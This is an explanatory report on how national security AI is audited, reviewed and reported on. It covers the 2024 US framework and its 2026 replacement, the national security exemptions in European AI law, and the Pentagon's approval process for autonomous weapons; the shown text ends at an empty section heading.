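# Auditing, reporting and review of high-risk AI in national security agencies

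## What oversight of secret AI systems involves

Oversight of national security AI involves testing the systems that armed forces and intelligence agencies use, deciding whether to approve them, inspecting how people work with them, and reporting failures to someone outside the programme. Civilian agencies face the same tasks with their own software, but secrecy makes faults in national security systems harder to notice. The people who usually spot a faulty government system, such as someone it has wronged, a journalist or a losing bidder, often do not know that a secret one exists.

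One well-known military example is Maven, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) set up in 2017. Its software picks out and labels objects in imagery and video, which helps commanders locate things and points analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Maven is one "use case", meaning a particular use of an AI system. The same model can have many use cases, each with its own risk. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026. Those that GAO examined included automatic target recognition, in which software finds possible targets in sensor data, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

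Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI also increasingly drives cyber operations. She warns that American and foreign cyber tools acting on their own could turn a clash into an armed conflict that nobody chose. Inside the United States, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security run facial recognition and social media monitoring programmes. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, counts these programmes among the intelligence uses of AI and says they directly affect Americans' constitutional rights.

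US law defines national security systems as government information systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons or cryptology, and exempts them from most civilian technology rules. Presidential rules reserve extra review for "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously harm security, rights or safety.

### Evaluation, audit, review and reporting

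People often use these four words loosely, but each activity reveals different facts. In an imaginary case, an intelligence agency buys a tool that compares faces from cameras at a railway station with a watchlist and alerts an analyst when it finds a match.

An evaluation is a technical test of what a system does and how often it fails. To evaluate a facial recognition tool, testers would run it on photographs of people whose identity they already know, then count the false matches and the misses. They could also compare error rates between groups. *Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (2024), given to a House committee, cites a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which some systems misidentified African American and Asian faces as much as 100 times as often as those of white men.

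The tool's performance at the station depends on more than its error rates. Suppose it wrongly flags one unlisted face in 1,000 and recognises nine listed faces in ten. If 100,000 people walk past the cameras and ten of them are on the watchlist, the analysts will get about 100 false alerts and nine true ones. The evaluation provides the two rates, but not the number of listed people in the crowd or what analysts do with an alert.

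That last matter belongs to an audit, in which someone other than those responsible examines records and evidence to determine whether a system or programme meets stated criteria. An auditor would check a sample of alerts against the agency's written rules to see whether a trained analyst confirmed each match before anyone acted on it. The auditor would also check the system's settings. Many law enforcement bodies, including the FBI, configure their systems to return candidates for every search, however weak the match, according to Laperruque. A laboratory test run with a stricter setting would not reveal this. But an auditor measures conduct against criteria that someone else wrote, so an agency with no rule about blurred images can pass its audit even if it searches on them every day.

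Reviewers decide whether the agency should be scanning a railway station at all. In a pre-deployment review, they decide whether a system may go ahead before anyone develops or fields it. They weigh the test results, legal advice and the tool's purpose, so they need good records to decide well. Their approval can become outdated if the tool or its use changes, for example when the supplier updates the model or a second unit connects it to cameras at a demonstration. Ongoing review therefore repeats the check while the system is in use and requires fresh approval after changes. Many regimes also allow a waiver, which is formal permission to skip a required safeguard or review.

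A reporting duty obliges an agency to tell a named recipient about its systems, exceptions or failures by a set time. The agency with the face-matching tool might have to list it every year for a parliamentary committee, and to notify the committee within days of any incident, meaning a failure, unintended behaviour or near miss in testing or use. Reporting takes the least effort of these checks, but it is also the one that fails most easily even when an agency acts in good faith, because the agency can report only what its staff have noticed. If no one questions a false match, it will not be reported.

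### What separates one regime from another

Oversight regimes differ in what sets off scrutiny, when it happens, who carries it out and what follows from a bad finding.

The trigger for oversight may be a type of system, such as any autonomous weapon, a level of risk, an incident, or a request. GAO's October 2026 report, for example, originated in a provision of a 2024 Senate committee report. Triggers work best for separate, visible acts. Patel observes that AI supporting battlefield command may run in the background around the clock, so a legislature that wants notice of important decisions must first define which decisions count as important.

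Oversight findings can change more when they come early. An agency can reject a weak product at little cost before signing a contract, but withdrawing is expensive once units have trained on the product and planned around it. Policies may also change before a late review is finished. In January 2026, between the Senate's request and GAO's answer, the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy that prioritized speed.

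A binding review stops the activity if the finding is negative, while an advisory review only makes recommendations. GAO's audits are advisory. An advisory finding can still have influence if its recipient controls funding or can publish it, though secrecy limits publication.

Who reviews a system matters as much as any of this. Commanders, programme managers, test staff and agency lawyers work inside the chain of command or close to it. They have the clearances, know the system and can halt it the same day, but they also answer to the people who want it in service. Chief AI officers, now in place at all the major US national security agencies, face this tension within a single job. Patel notes that they must promote the use of AI and also ensure that it is well tested and respects rights. She sees a risk in splitting the job too, since a separate oversight office may be sidelined.

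The next layer of oversight is the department's internal watchdogs. The strongest in the United States is the inspector general, a statutory officer who audits and investigates a department and reports both to its head and to Congress. Privacy and civil liberties offices, also inside the department, have less power. Patel writes that they have historically lacked the access and resources they need.

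Legislatures, courts and independent boards are outside the department, so no commander can reassign their members. But they depend on the department for most of what they know, and they tend to act late. In a lecture that Carnegie Mellon University reported in March 2026, Deeks described Congress and the courts as the two main checks on the executive in this area, but called both imperfect and reactive.

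### Why the ordinary checks are weak

When a civilian agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person normally gets a letter, which makes it possible to appeal. *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, a 2024 Just Security proposal for a new oversight board, starts from the problem that people singled out by secret systems rarely receive notice, so they have nothing to contest. Those who do find out and sue face classified evidence and a government that uses secrecy to block review. The White House budget office's 2024 rules on federal AI required notice and a chance to challenge decisions, but exempted national security systems.

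Few cases therefore reach a judge. Even when one does, the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, says judges are unlikely to rule on who was responsible, because they are unfamiliar with the technology and defer to the executive. Classification can hide even which agency acted. For example, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried out an American drone strike that killed civilians.

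Procurement does little to help with oversight. The public generally does not know what the government's contracts contain, and the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request official records, does not apply to contractors. This exclusion matters more for AI than for many other purchases because the contractor may hold the training data and test results.

Congress can see more than the public can, but Deeks writes in Just Security that thin staffing, limited expertise and politics limit what it does with that access. Both parties also largely agree that AI is the key to prevailing over China, and legislators who hold that view have little reason to slow a programme down.

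### The double black box

Deeks calls the combined problem the "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy that keeps outsiders from seeing national security decisions. The inner box is the AI model, whose users and even programmers generally cannot trace how it reached a given output, so officials who rely on it cannot fully explain their decisions.

Deeks's book excerpt at the Miller Center describes how AI makes oversight harder for government lawyers, legislators and senior officials. A lawyer asked to approve an operation can question a human planner about their reasons, but cannot readily find out which factors an algorithm weighed or whether a contractor trained it on data that the government had collected without a required warrant. Engineers then gain influence over legal questions, because they build values into a system when they choose which outcomes it should favour. Legislators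 may not learn why a weapon failed or whether analysts used AI to write a key intelligence report, so, as Patel summarises the argument, they may not know which incidents to investigate. Senior officials are not much better placed. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, interviewed numerous officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

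Much of this is a forecast based on the known properties of secrecy and AI. In Deeks's most telling precedent, which involved conventional software rather than AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that supervises them. It is reasonable to expect more such errors with neural networks, but the example does not show how many.

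Opacity and secrecy also call for different treatment. Testers can count a model's false matches without knowing why it made them, so opacity does limited harm to evaluation. It does far more harm where the law requires a reason, such as why one person rather than another became a target. Secrecy is partly a choice. Patel notes that the government released some of the surveillance court's opinions, with redactions, after Congress required it to consider declassifying significant ones. She infers that agencies could disclose more about their AI than people commonly assume.

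### The exemptions in European AI law

General AI legislation could have supplied some of the missing checks. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to show that the systems meet set requirements and to monitor them after sale. These duties are civilian counterparts of pre-deployment and ongoing review. But in the Council of the EU's adopted text, Article 2(3) excludes any system placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. Under the same paragraph, the Act does not affect "the competences of the Member States concerning national security". The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one.

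The AI Act's preamble justifies excluding military uses partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). Plixavra Vogiatzoglou disputes the breadth of the national security exception in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice confined the national security exception in EU law to purely governmental activity, but the Act extends it to private firms. A future ruling could narrow the Act's exception. It already covers only systems used "exclusively" for purposes such as national security, so a product that police also use for ordinary law enforcement remains under the Act. Vogiatzoglou expects the exception to matter less in practice than its wording suggests, because agencies that lack the money to build their own tools will often buy such dual-use products. Campaigners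 fear instead that governments will stretch "national security", which has no common definition across member states, to cover border management.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (Council of Europe, 2024). A state may apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but under Article 3(2) it "shall not be required to" do so. Article 3(2) also includes the understanding that these activities will be "conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human rights law, and will respect democratic institutions.

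Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a blanket exemption. That is a fair description of its effect on procedural requirements. A state that relies on the paragraph need not apply the convention's requirements to document risks, monitor systems or, where appropriate, test them before first use and after significant changes. The state must still respect human rights, but without the procedures that would show whether an agency is doing so.

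The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. As of October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States, Britain and Canada had signed but not ratified it.

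## The US presidential rules of 2024 and their replacement in 2026

Presidents, rather than Congress, have set the US government-wide rules for national security AI. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a 12-page rulebook, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026 and gave officials 90 days to write a replacement.

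A hypothetical intelligence agency tool illustrates what changed. It uses travel records, intercepted messages and informants' reports to score people for signs of terrorist links, and proposes the highest scorers for a watchlist. An analyst reads each proposal and decides whether to add the name. People on the list may lose a visa, a security clearance or the chance to board a flight, usually without learning why.

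### What the 2024 framework prohibited

The framework covered AI used as a component of a national security system, whether an agency had built or bought it and whether it was new or already in service. Other federal AI came under memorandum M-24-10, issued in 2024 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The framework did not apply when an agency was only testing a supplier's product to decide whether to buy it, so the watchlist tool could go through a trial before any safeguard applied.

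Agencies had to check the tool against nine prohibited uses. They could not use AI to profile or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to unlawfully burden free speech or access to a lawyer, to unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race or religion, or to infer such traits from biometric data alone. With narrow exceptions, they could not use it to infer people's emotions. AI could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration status or entry to the country. Agencies could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning, or use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and supervision by trained staff. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

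The watchlist tool would pass most of these tests easily, but the rule on constitutional rights was less clear-cut. If the tool scored people only for attending political protests, it would break the rule. If it combined protest attendance with travel to a conflict zone, the agency could argue that it was not profiling anyone "solely" for exercising a right. The prohibitions also depended on an agency's "intent or purpose", so they would not clearly cover a model that had learned to give weight to religious practice without anyone intending it. The agency would have to catch that problem later, when it tested for bias.

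### How a use became high-impact

The agency next had to decide whether the tool was high-impact. Under the framework, that label covered risks to international norms and democratic values as well as to security, rights and safety, but only if the AI's output was a principal basis for the decision. With that condition alone, the agency could easily have avoided the label by saying that the analyst's judgement, rather than the score, was the principal basis for each listing. The framework made that harder by listing activities that were presumed to be high-impact, for which it was enough that the AI "controls or significantly influences the outcomes".

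One of the seven listed activities was classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat, in order to inform decisions that could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights. The watchlist tool fits this almost word for word. The other entries were:

- real-time biometric tracking for military or police action
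- immigration determinations
- activities on M-24-10's own list, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on entry to the country
- work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- malicious software that AI could rewrite or spread without human oversight
- finished intelligence analysis that AI alone produced

Department heads could add categories, and had to publish their additions except where classification prevented it. Autonomous weapons followed a separate Pentagon directive.

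### The minimum practices

Agencies had 180 days to put in place the 12 minimum practices required for high-impact uses. That period ended in April 2025, three months after Trump took office.

The practices began with a risk and impact assessment. For the watchlist tool, the agency would state its purpose, show with figures or reasoned analysis that it would do the job better than alternatives such as hiring more analysts, and document how it might fail, for example by confusing two people who share a name or treating two spellings of one Arabic name as two people. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks, the agency was not supposed to use the tool. The assessment also covered data. If the agency could not see a supplier's training data, it had to obtain a description of the data, then judge where it came from and whether it covered the range of cases the tool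 would handle.

The agency also had to test the tool "in a realistic context". It could run the tool on old records and compare the proposals with what investigators later learned. This is harder than testing a face matcher, because nobody establishes the truth about most of the people a watchlist tool scores. If testers treat past listings as correct, a tool that repeats analysts' mistakes will score well. The framework did not address this problem, though it encouraged agencies to finish their testing with closely monitored pilots.

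A reviewer not directly involved in development then had to evaluate the tool for its planned use, "to the extent practicable". The reviewer's independence was modest, because the chief AI officer could be the evaluator and also had a duty to remove barriers to AI within the agency. Agencies also had to look for large differences in performance between demographic groups, where applicable, and reduce anything that might contribute to unlawful discrimination.

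The framework required agencies to train analysts on the particular tool, including its limits and expected failures, to guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily), and to make clear who was accountable for each decision. An analyst who approves nearly every proposal may be relying on the tool too much, or the tool may be very good. A supervisor could find out which by inserting proposals known to be wrong and counting how many the analyst rejects. The framework left the choice of method to each agency.

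Once the tool was in use, the agency had to monitor and test it regularly, share the results with its operators, and periodically review whether its risks or surroundings had changed. The agency also had to give staff a protected channel for reporting unsafe or prohibited uses.

If AI informed an adverse employment decision about a government worker, which could include the loss of a security clearance, the framework generally required the agency to notify the worker and, where practicable, to offer human reconsideration. The minimum practices gave nobody else a similar right, so an agency did not have to tell a traveller that AI had proposed their name for a watchlist.

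### Inventories, boards and waivers

Each agency had to make an annual inventory of its high-impact uses and send it to the president's national security adviser. The entry for the watchlist tool would describe its purpose, its expected benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing those risks. The framework did not require agencies to send the inventory to Congress or publish a version of it.

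Agencies also had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI governance board, if they had not already done so. The chief AI officer or a designated official chaired the board, which included senior officials responsible for technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy and civil liberties, purchasing, budgets, law and the relevant mission. The board had to meet as often as necessary to check that AI was performing as intended, but the framework did not require it to vote on individual uses. Each agency decided which official could approve deployment, so the manager who wanted the watchlist tool might also be the one who approved it.

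A chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular application for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to consult privacy and civil liberties officers or other relevant officials, and then justify the decision in writing. The acceptable grounds were that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security.

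If the agency wanted to deploy a new version of the watchlist tool within days of an attack, its chief AI officer could waive the independent evaluation but could not delegate that decision. The officer would have to tell the agency's leaders immediately, and the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Privacy officers would include the waiver in their annual reports, as far as the protection of sources and methods allowed. The framework guaranteed the public only the total number of waivers and how many were active.

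No outside body could stop the tool under these rules. An agency that skipped a step would disobey a presidential instruction, but the framework created no right that anyone could enforce in court.

### What NSPM-11 changed

Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The section does not name the 2024 framework, but the phrase almost certainly covers it because officials wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25. The internal rules that agencies wrote under the framework may also count as associated guidance, or they may stand until agency heads update them, which NSPM-11 requires once the new guidance is out.

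NSPM-11 sets out its policy in four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, broadly available "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** agencies must adapt commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where commercial ones are unsuitable.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test it and ensure that no supplier can disable or materially alter it without the government's approval.
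- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance.

The memorandum also orders an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the development of standard testing methods.

Under the accountability pillar, commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations, but NSPM-11 does not specify how they must show compliance. The head of the agency with the watchlist tool is responsible for its lawful use, but the memorandum does not require anyone to check a sample of listings or to tell the head about a mistaken one. Officials can hold a commander to account only after an error comes to light, and someone wrongly listed in secret is poorly placed to expose the error.

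A new governance policy was supposed to provide the missing detail. Section 3(c) ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the OMB director to issue it within 90 days, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the structure of this interagency committee as part of the cybersecurity rules for national security systems. The policy and a classified annex to NSPM-11 were both due on 3 September 2026.

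It is unclear whether officials met that deadline. There is no known public copy of the governance policy or announcement of the annex. Both documents may still exist, since the annex is meant to be secret and NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish the policy.

### M-25-21 as a model for the new policy

Section 3(c) gives one strong clue to the policy's contents by saying that it should "maximize consistency" with the rules for civilian systems, such as OMB memorandum M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". OMB issued M-25-21 in April 2025 to replace M-24-10. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the new memorandum merged the older "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a single high-impact one, but retained testing, impact assessments, monitoring and waivers.

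The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. Agencies must then follow seven practices. They must test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it in use, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment.

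Parts of this are firmer than the 2024 framework. Someone in the agency who took no part in development must review the impact assessment, without the qualification "to the extent practicable". The person who accepts the risk must sign for it. If a use does not comply with the practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. The grounds for waivers are similar to those of 2024. Chief AI officers have 30 days to report a waiver, rather than three, but agencies must publish a summary of each one as far as law and policy allow. The rules leave a notable gap for small, short pilots, which a chief AI officer can certify to go ahead with the safeguards applied only where practicable.

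If officials applied all these duties to secret systems, a person on a watchlist could gain a chance to appeal, which the 2024 framework did not provide. But the same memorandum, M-25-21, does not cover national security systems, and its high-impact practices do not apply to intelligence agencies even when they use ordinary systems. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are also exempt from its annual inventory. Officials could achieve "consistency" by copying these exemptions as well as the duties.

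### The watchlist tool after June 2026

The watchlist tool might not count as high-impact under a policy modelled on M-25-21. The memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, and of foreign nationals seeking access to the United States, but it does not mention watchlists. An intelligence agency that scores people abroad who have not applied to enter the country could argue that neither category fits. The tool might still meet the general definition because of its effect on civil liberties or privacy. But even the presumed cases count only if AI is a principal basis for the decision, so the agency could again argue that it relies mainly on its analysts' judgment. M-25-21 does state that a use can be high-impact despite human oversight.

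The table compares the 2024 requirements with what is publicly known about the rules since Trump signed NSPM-11. "Gone" means the presidential requirement has ended, although an agency may still follow the practice by choice or under another law.

| Step for the watchlist tool | 2024 framework | Since 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited purposes | Nine, including profiling people solely for exercising their rights | Shorter list: censorship, ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
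| High-impact status | Presumed, because the tool classifies people as suspected terrorists | Gone; unknown whether the new policy restores it |
| Risk and impact assessment | Required | Gone; M-25-21 would bring it back |
| Testing | Required in a realistic context | Still required, in general terms |
| Independent evaluation | Required where practicable | Gone; M-25-21 would bring back an internal review |
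| Check for demographic bias | Required where applicable | Gone as a separate step; constitutional protections remain |
| Operator training | Specific to the tool | A general AI curriculum; tool-specific training unknown |
| Human oversight | Clear accountability and a route to senior officials | Commanders and agency heads accountable; procedures unknown |
| Monitoring | Regular tests and periodic reviews | Officials must be able to monitor and correct the system; frequency unknown |
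| Annual inventory | Sent to the national security adviser | Gone; the new reporting requirements are unknown |
| AI governance board | Required | Gone; unknown whether the new policy requires one |
| Waivers of safeguards | Chief AI officer, for up to a year, with a report within three days | Unknown |

The remaining testing has a narrower purpose. NSPM-11 calls for "security and functionality measures" to protect qualities such as confidentiality, integrity and reliability. Those tests could show that the watchlist tool resists tampering and produces consistent results, but they don't have to check whether it wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another or does the job better than analysts working without it.

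### The case for the change and the objections

The administration argues that the old rules slowed agencies down. In NSPM-11, Trump accuses earlier administrations of imposing "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left forces dependent on single suppliers. The White House (2025) made a similar argument about civilian agencies when it issued M-25-21. Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, attributed those agencies' slow progress largely to "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

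Following 12 practices for every high-impact use takes time, and delaying a tool that could reveal an attack may lead to deaths. But neither NSPM-11 nor the fact sheet names a system that the 2024 rules delayed. The framework also allowed waivers when a safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations, though an official could fairly reply that justifying each waiver in writing is itself bureaucracy. Without figures on how long reviews took, outsiders cannot tell how much time the change has saved. As for ideology, the framework did instruct chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance, but the administration could have deleted that instruction and kept the impact assessments.

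In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights without telling agencies how to protect them. EPIC found no substitute for the 2024 framework's lists of prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices. It published this criticism four days after Trump signed the memorandum, which ordered a governance policy within three months. That policy may answer the objection, but if it is secret, the public cannot judge whether it does. Trump also rescinded the old rules immediately instead of keeping them until the new ones were ready.

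EPIC also objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections in the United States extend to many noncitizens. The same pillar requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution, without limiting that to citizens, and a presidential memorandum cannot take away constitutional rights. But the wording could still affect practice, for example if an official deciding how carefully to check the watchlist tool's errors read it as permission to worry less about permanent residents.

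Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took a more favourable view. Klare saw the memorandum as part of a turn towards caution, and described its testing requirements and ban on unlawful surveillance as a departure from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. That is fair relative to Trump's 2025 policies, but NSPM-11 requires less of agencies than the 2024 framework, which already had more detailed testing requirements.

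In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz, both fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that takes no institutional positions, assess the memorandum separately. Both support placing accountability within the chain of command. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements and puts accountability "where authority already lives". He adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and wants those means to include independent evaluation.

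Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in the policy, since the Biden memorandum also relied on human responsibility. He has doubts about implementation, because this kind of accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. He is right that the principle is similar, because the 2024 framework also left review to officials inside the executive branch. But it gave those officials specific tasks, deadlines and people to report to. Without those requirements, an agency head has to take the initiative to ask whether the watchlist tool works well.

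### Rules that a president can withdraw

One weakness of both the 2024 and 2026 rules is that a president can withdraw them at will. Changes to the framework were supposed to go through a committee of deputies at the National Security Council, yet NSPM-11 ended the framework in a single sentence after less than 20 months. Neither the framework nor NSPM-11 creates rights enforceable in court, so a wrongly listed traveller could not sue an agency for ignoring them.

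Duties that Congress has enacted are harder to remove. Privacy and civil liberties officers, for example, kept their oversight responsibilities after the rescission because those come from a statute that the framework only cited. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's assurance and accountability mechanisms, including its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, into defence and intelligence legislation and to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz also urges Congress to monitor national security AI closely through the annual defence bill. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed.

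Legislation would be harder to keep current. NSPM-11 directs agency heads to review their guidance every year because AI changes quickly, and Congress would struggle to revise technical tests at that pace. It could leave the tests to agencies and write into law only the duties that need not change with the technology, such as keeping an inventory and reporting waivers to a named committee. Without such a law, a future president could discard NSPM-11 and any policy written under it as easily as Trump discarded NSM-25.

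## Approval of autonomous weapons before development and fielding

Autonomous weapons have their own rules, which are older than both presidential memoranda. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another update in NSPM-11, but the 2023 version is the latest known to be public. Under that version, three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding, when a weapon becomes available for operations.

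### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it. The definition does not depend on how advanced the software is. The Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, could find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself decades before modern machine learning.

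A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target by itself. The operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of six enemy tanks on a certain road. A model of tank is too general to qualify, so a missile sent to destroy any tank of a given model it comes across is autonomous.

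People outside the Pentagon use the term "autonomous weapon" in many other ways. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap and favours updating the department's definitions over replacing them.

The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers much of the software, such as Maven, that recommends targets to commanders. Mistakes in recommending targets can be just as deadly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken American strike on an Iranian girls' school, which targeting data had labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A review of the weapon would not have revealed the error.

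### Exemptions from senior review

Four kinds of weapon come under the directive but do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming

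The three exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only when the target is materiel (equipment). A weapon that selects people as targets needs senior review unless it receives a waiver. An exempt weapon can still kill people, because an attacking aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside.

The defensive exemptions make sense because there may be too little time for someone to approve each shot. A ship's crew, for example, may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles. The targets are also easier to recognise than most, since few civilian objects fly towards a warship as fast as a missile.

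It is less clear who should decide that a weapon is exempt from senior review. The directive calls for a written record of that decision before formal development and again before fielding, but does not name an official outside the programme who must confirm it. An internal working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the military service or agency asks, and a programme manager who wants to avoid months of scrutiny has a reason not to request that advice.

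### The two approvals

Three officials must all approve an autonomous weapon at each of two reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees weapons buying, at the second.

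Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and after a preliminary design review for smaller ones. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the policy did not cover earlier science and technology work. At that time even advanced projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental. The Pentagon can use an unapproved weapon in tests and exercises, but a weapon sent on operations needs the second review even if it is called a prototype.

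The officials examine designs and plans at the first review, and mostly results at the second:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
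| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take it into account | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, and engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the weapon and switch it off |
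| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It sets no maximum error rate, so the officials must decide how many mistaken strikes are acceptable for each weapon. Leaving this to them is reasonable for a rule that covers both missile interceptors and attack drones, but outsiders cannot tell whether they apply the same standard to each.

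The approving officials do not test the weapons themselves. They are supported by a working group of policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI, legal and Joint Staff representatives (DefenseScoop, 2023). Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the group's job was "to essentially put the paper package together". All its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so it has no outside experts. The quality of the review depends heavily on whether the group includes unwelcome test results in the package.

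### Waivers for urgent military need

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver in cases of urgent military need. The deputy secretary can waive one review or both. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers.

There is a case for allowing waivers. If an enemy began to jam the radio links that American drones depend on, a version that could find targets without a link might save a unit under attack, and people could die while a lengthy review was under way. But urgent needs are common in war, and a weapon's faults are most likely to go unnoticed when it is fielded in a hurry. Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaign group, counted the waiver among the significant loopholes that the Pentagon kept from the 2012 policy.

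The waiver lifts the requirements for senior approval but does not cover the directive's separate duties to test weapons and review their legality. Under a waiver, senior officials no longer have to check that the testers and lawyers have finished their work.

### Human judgment without manual control

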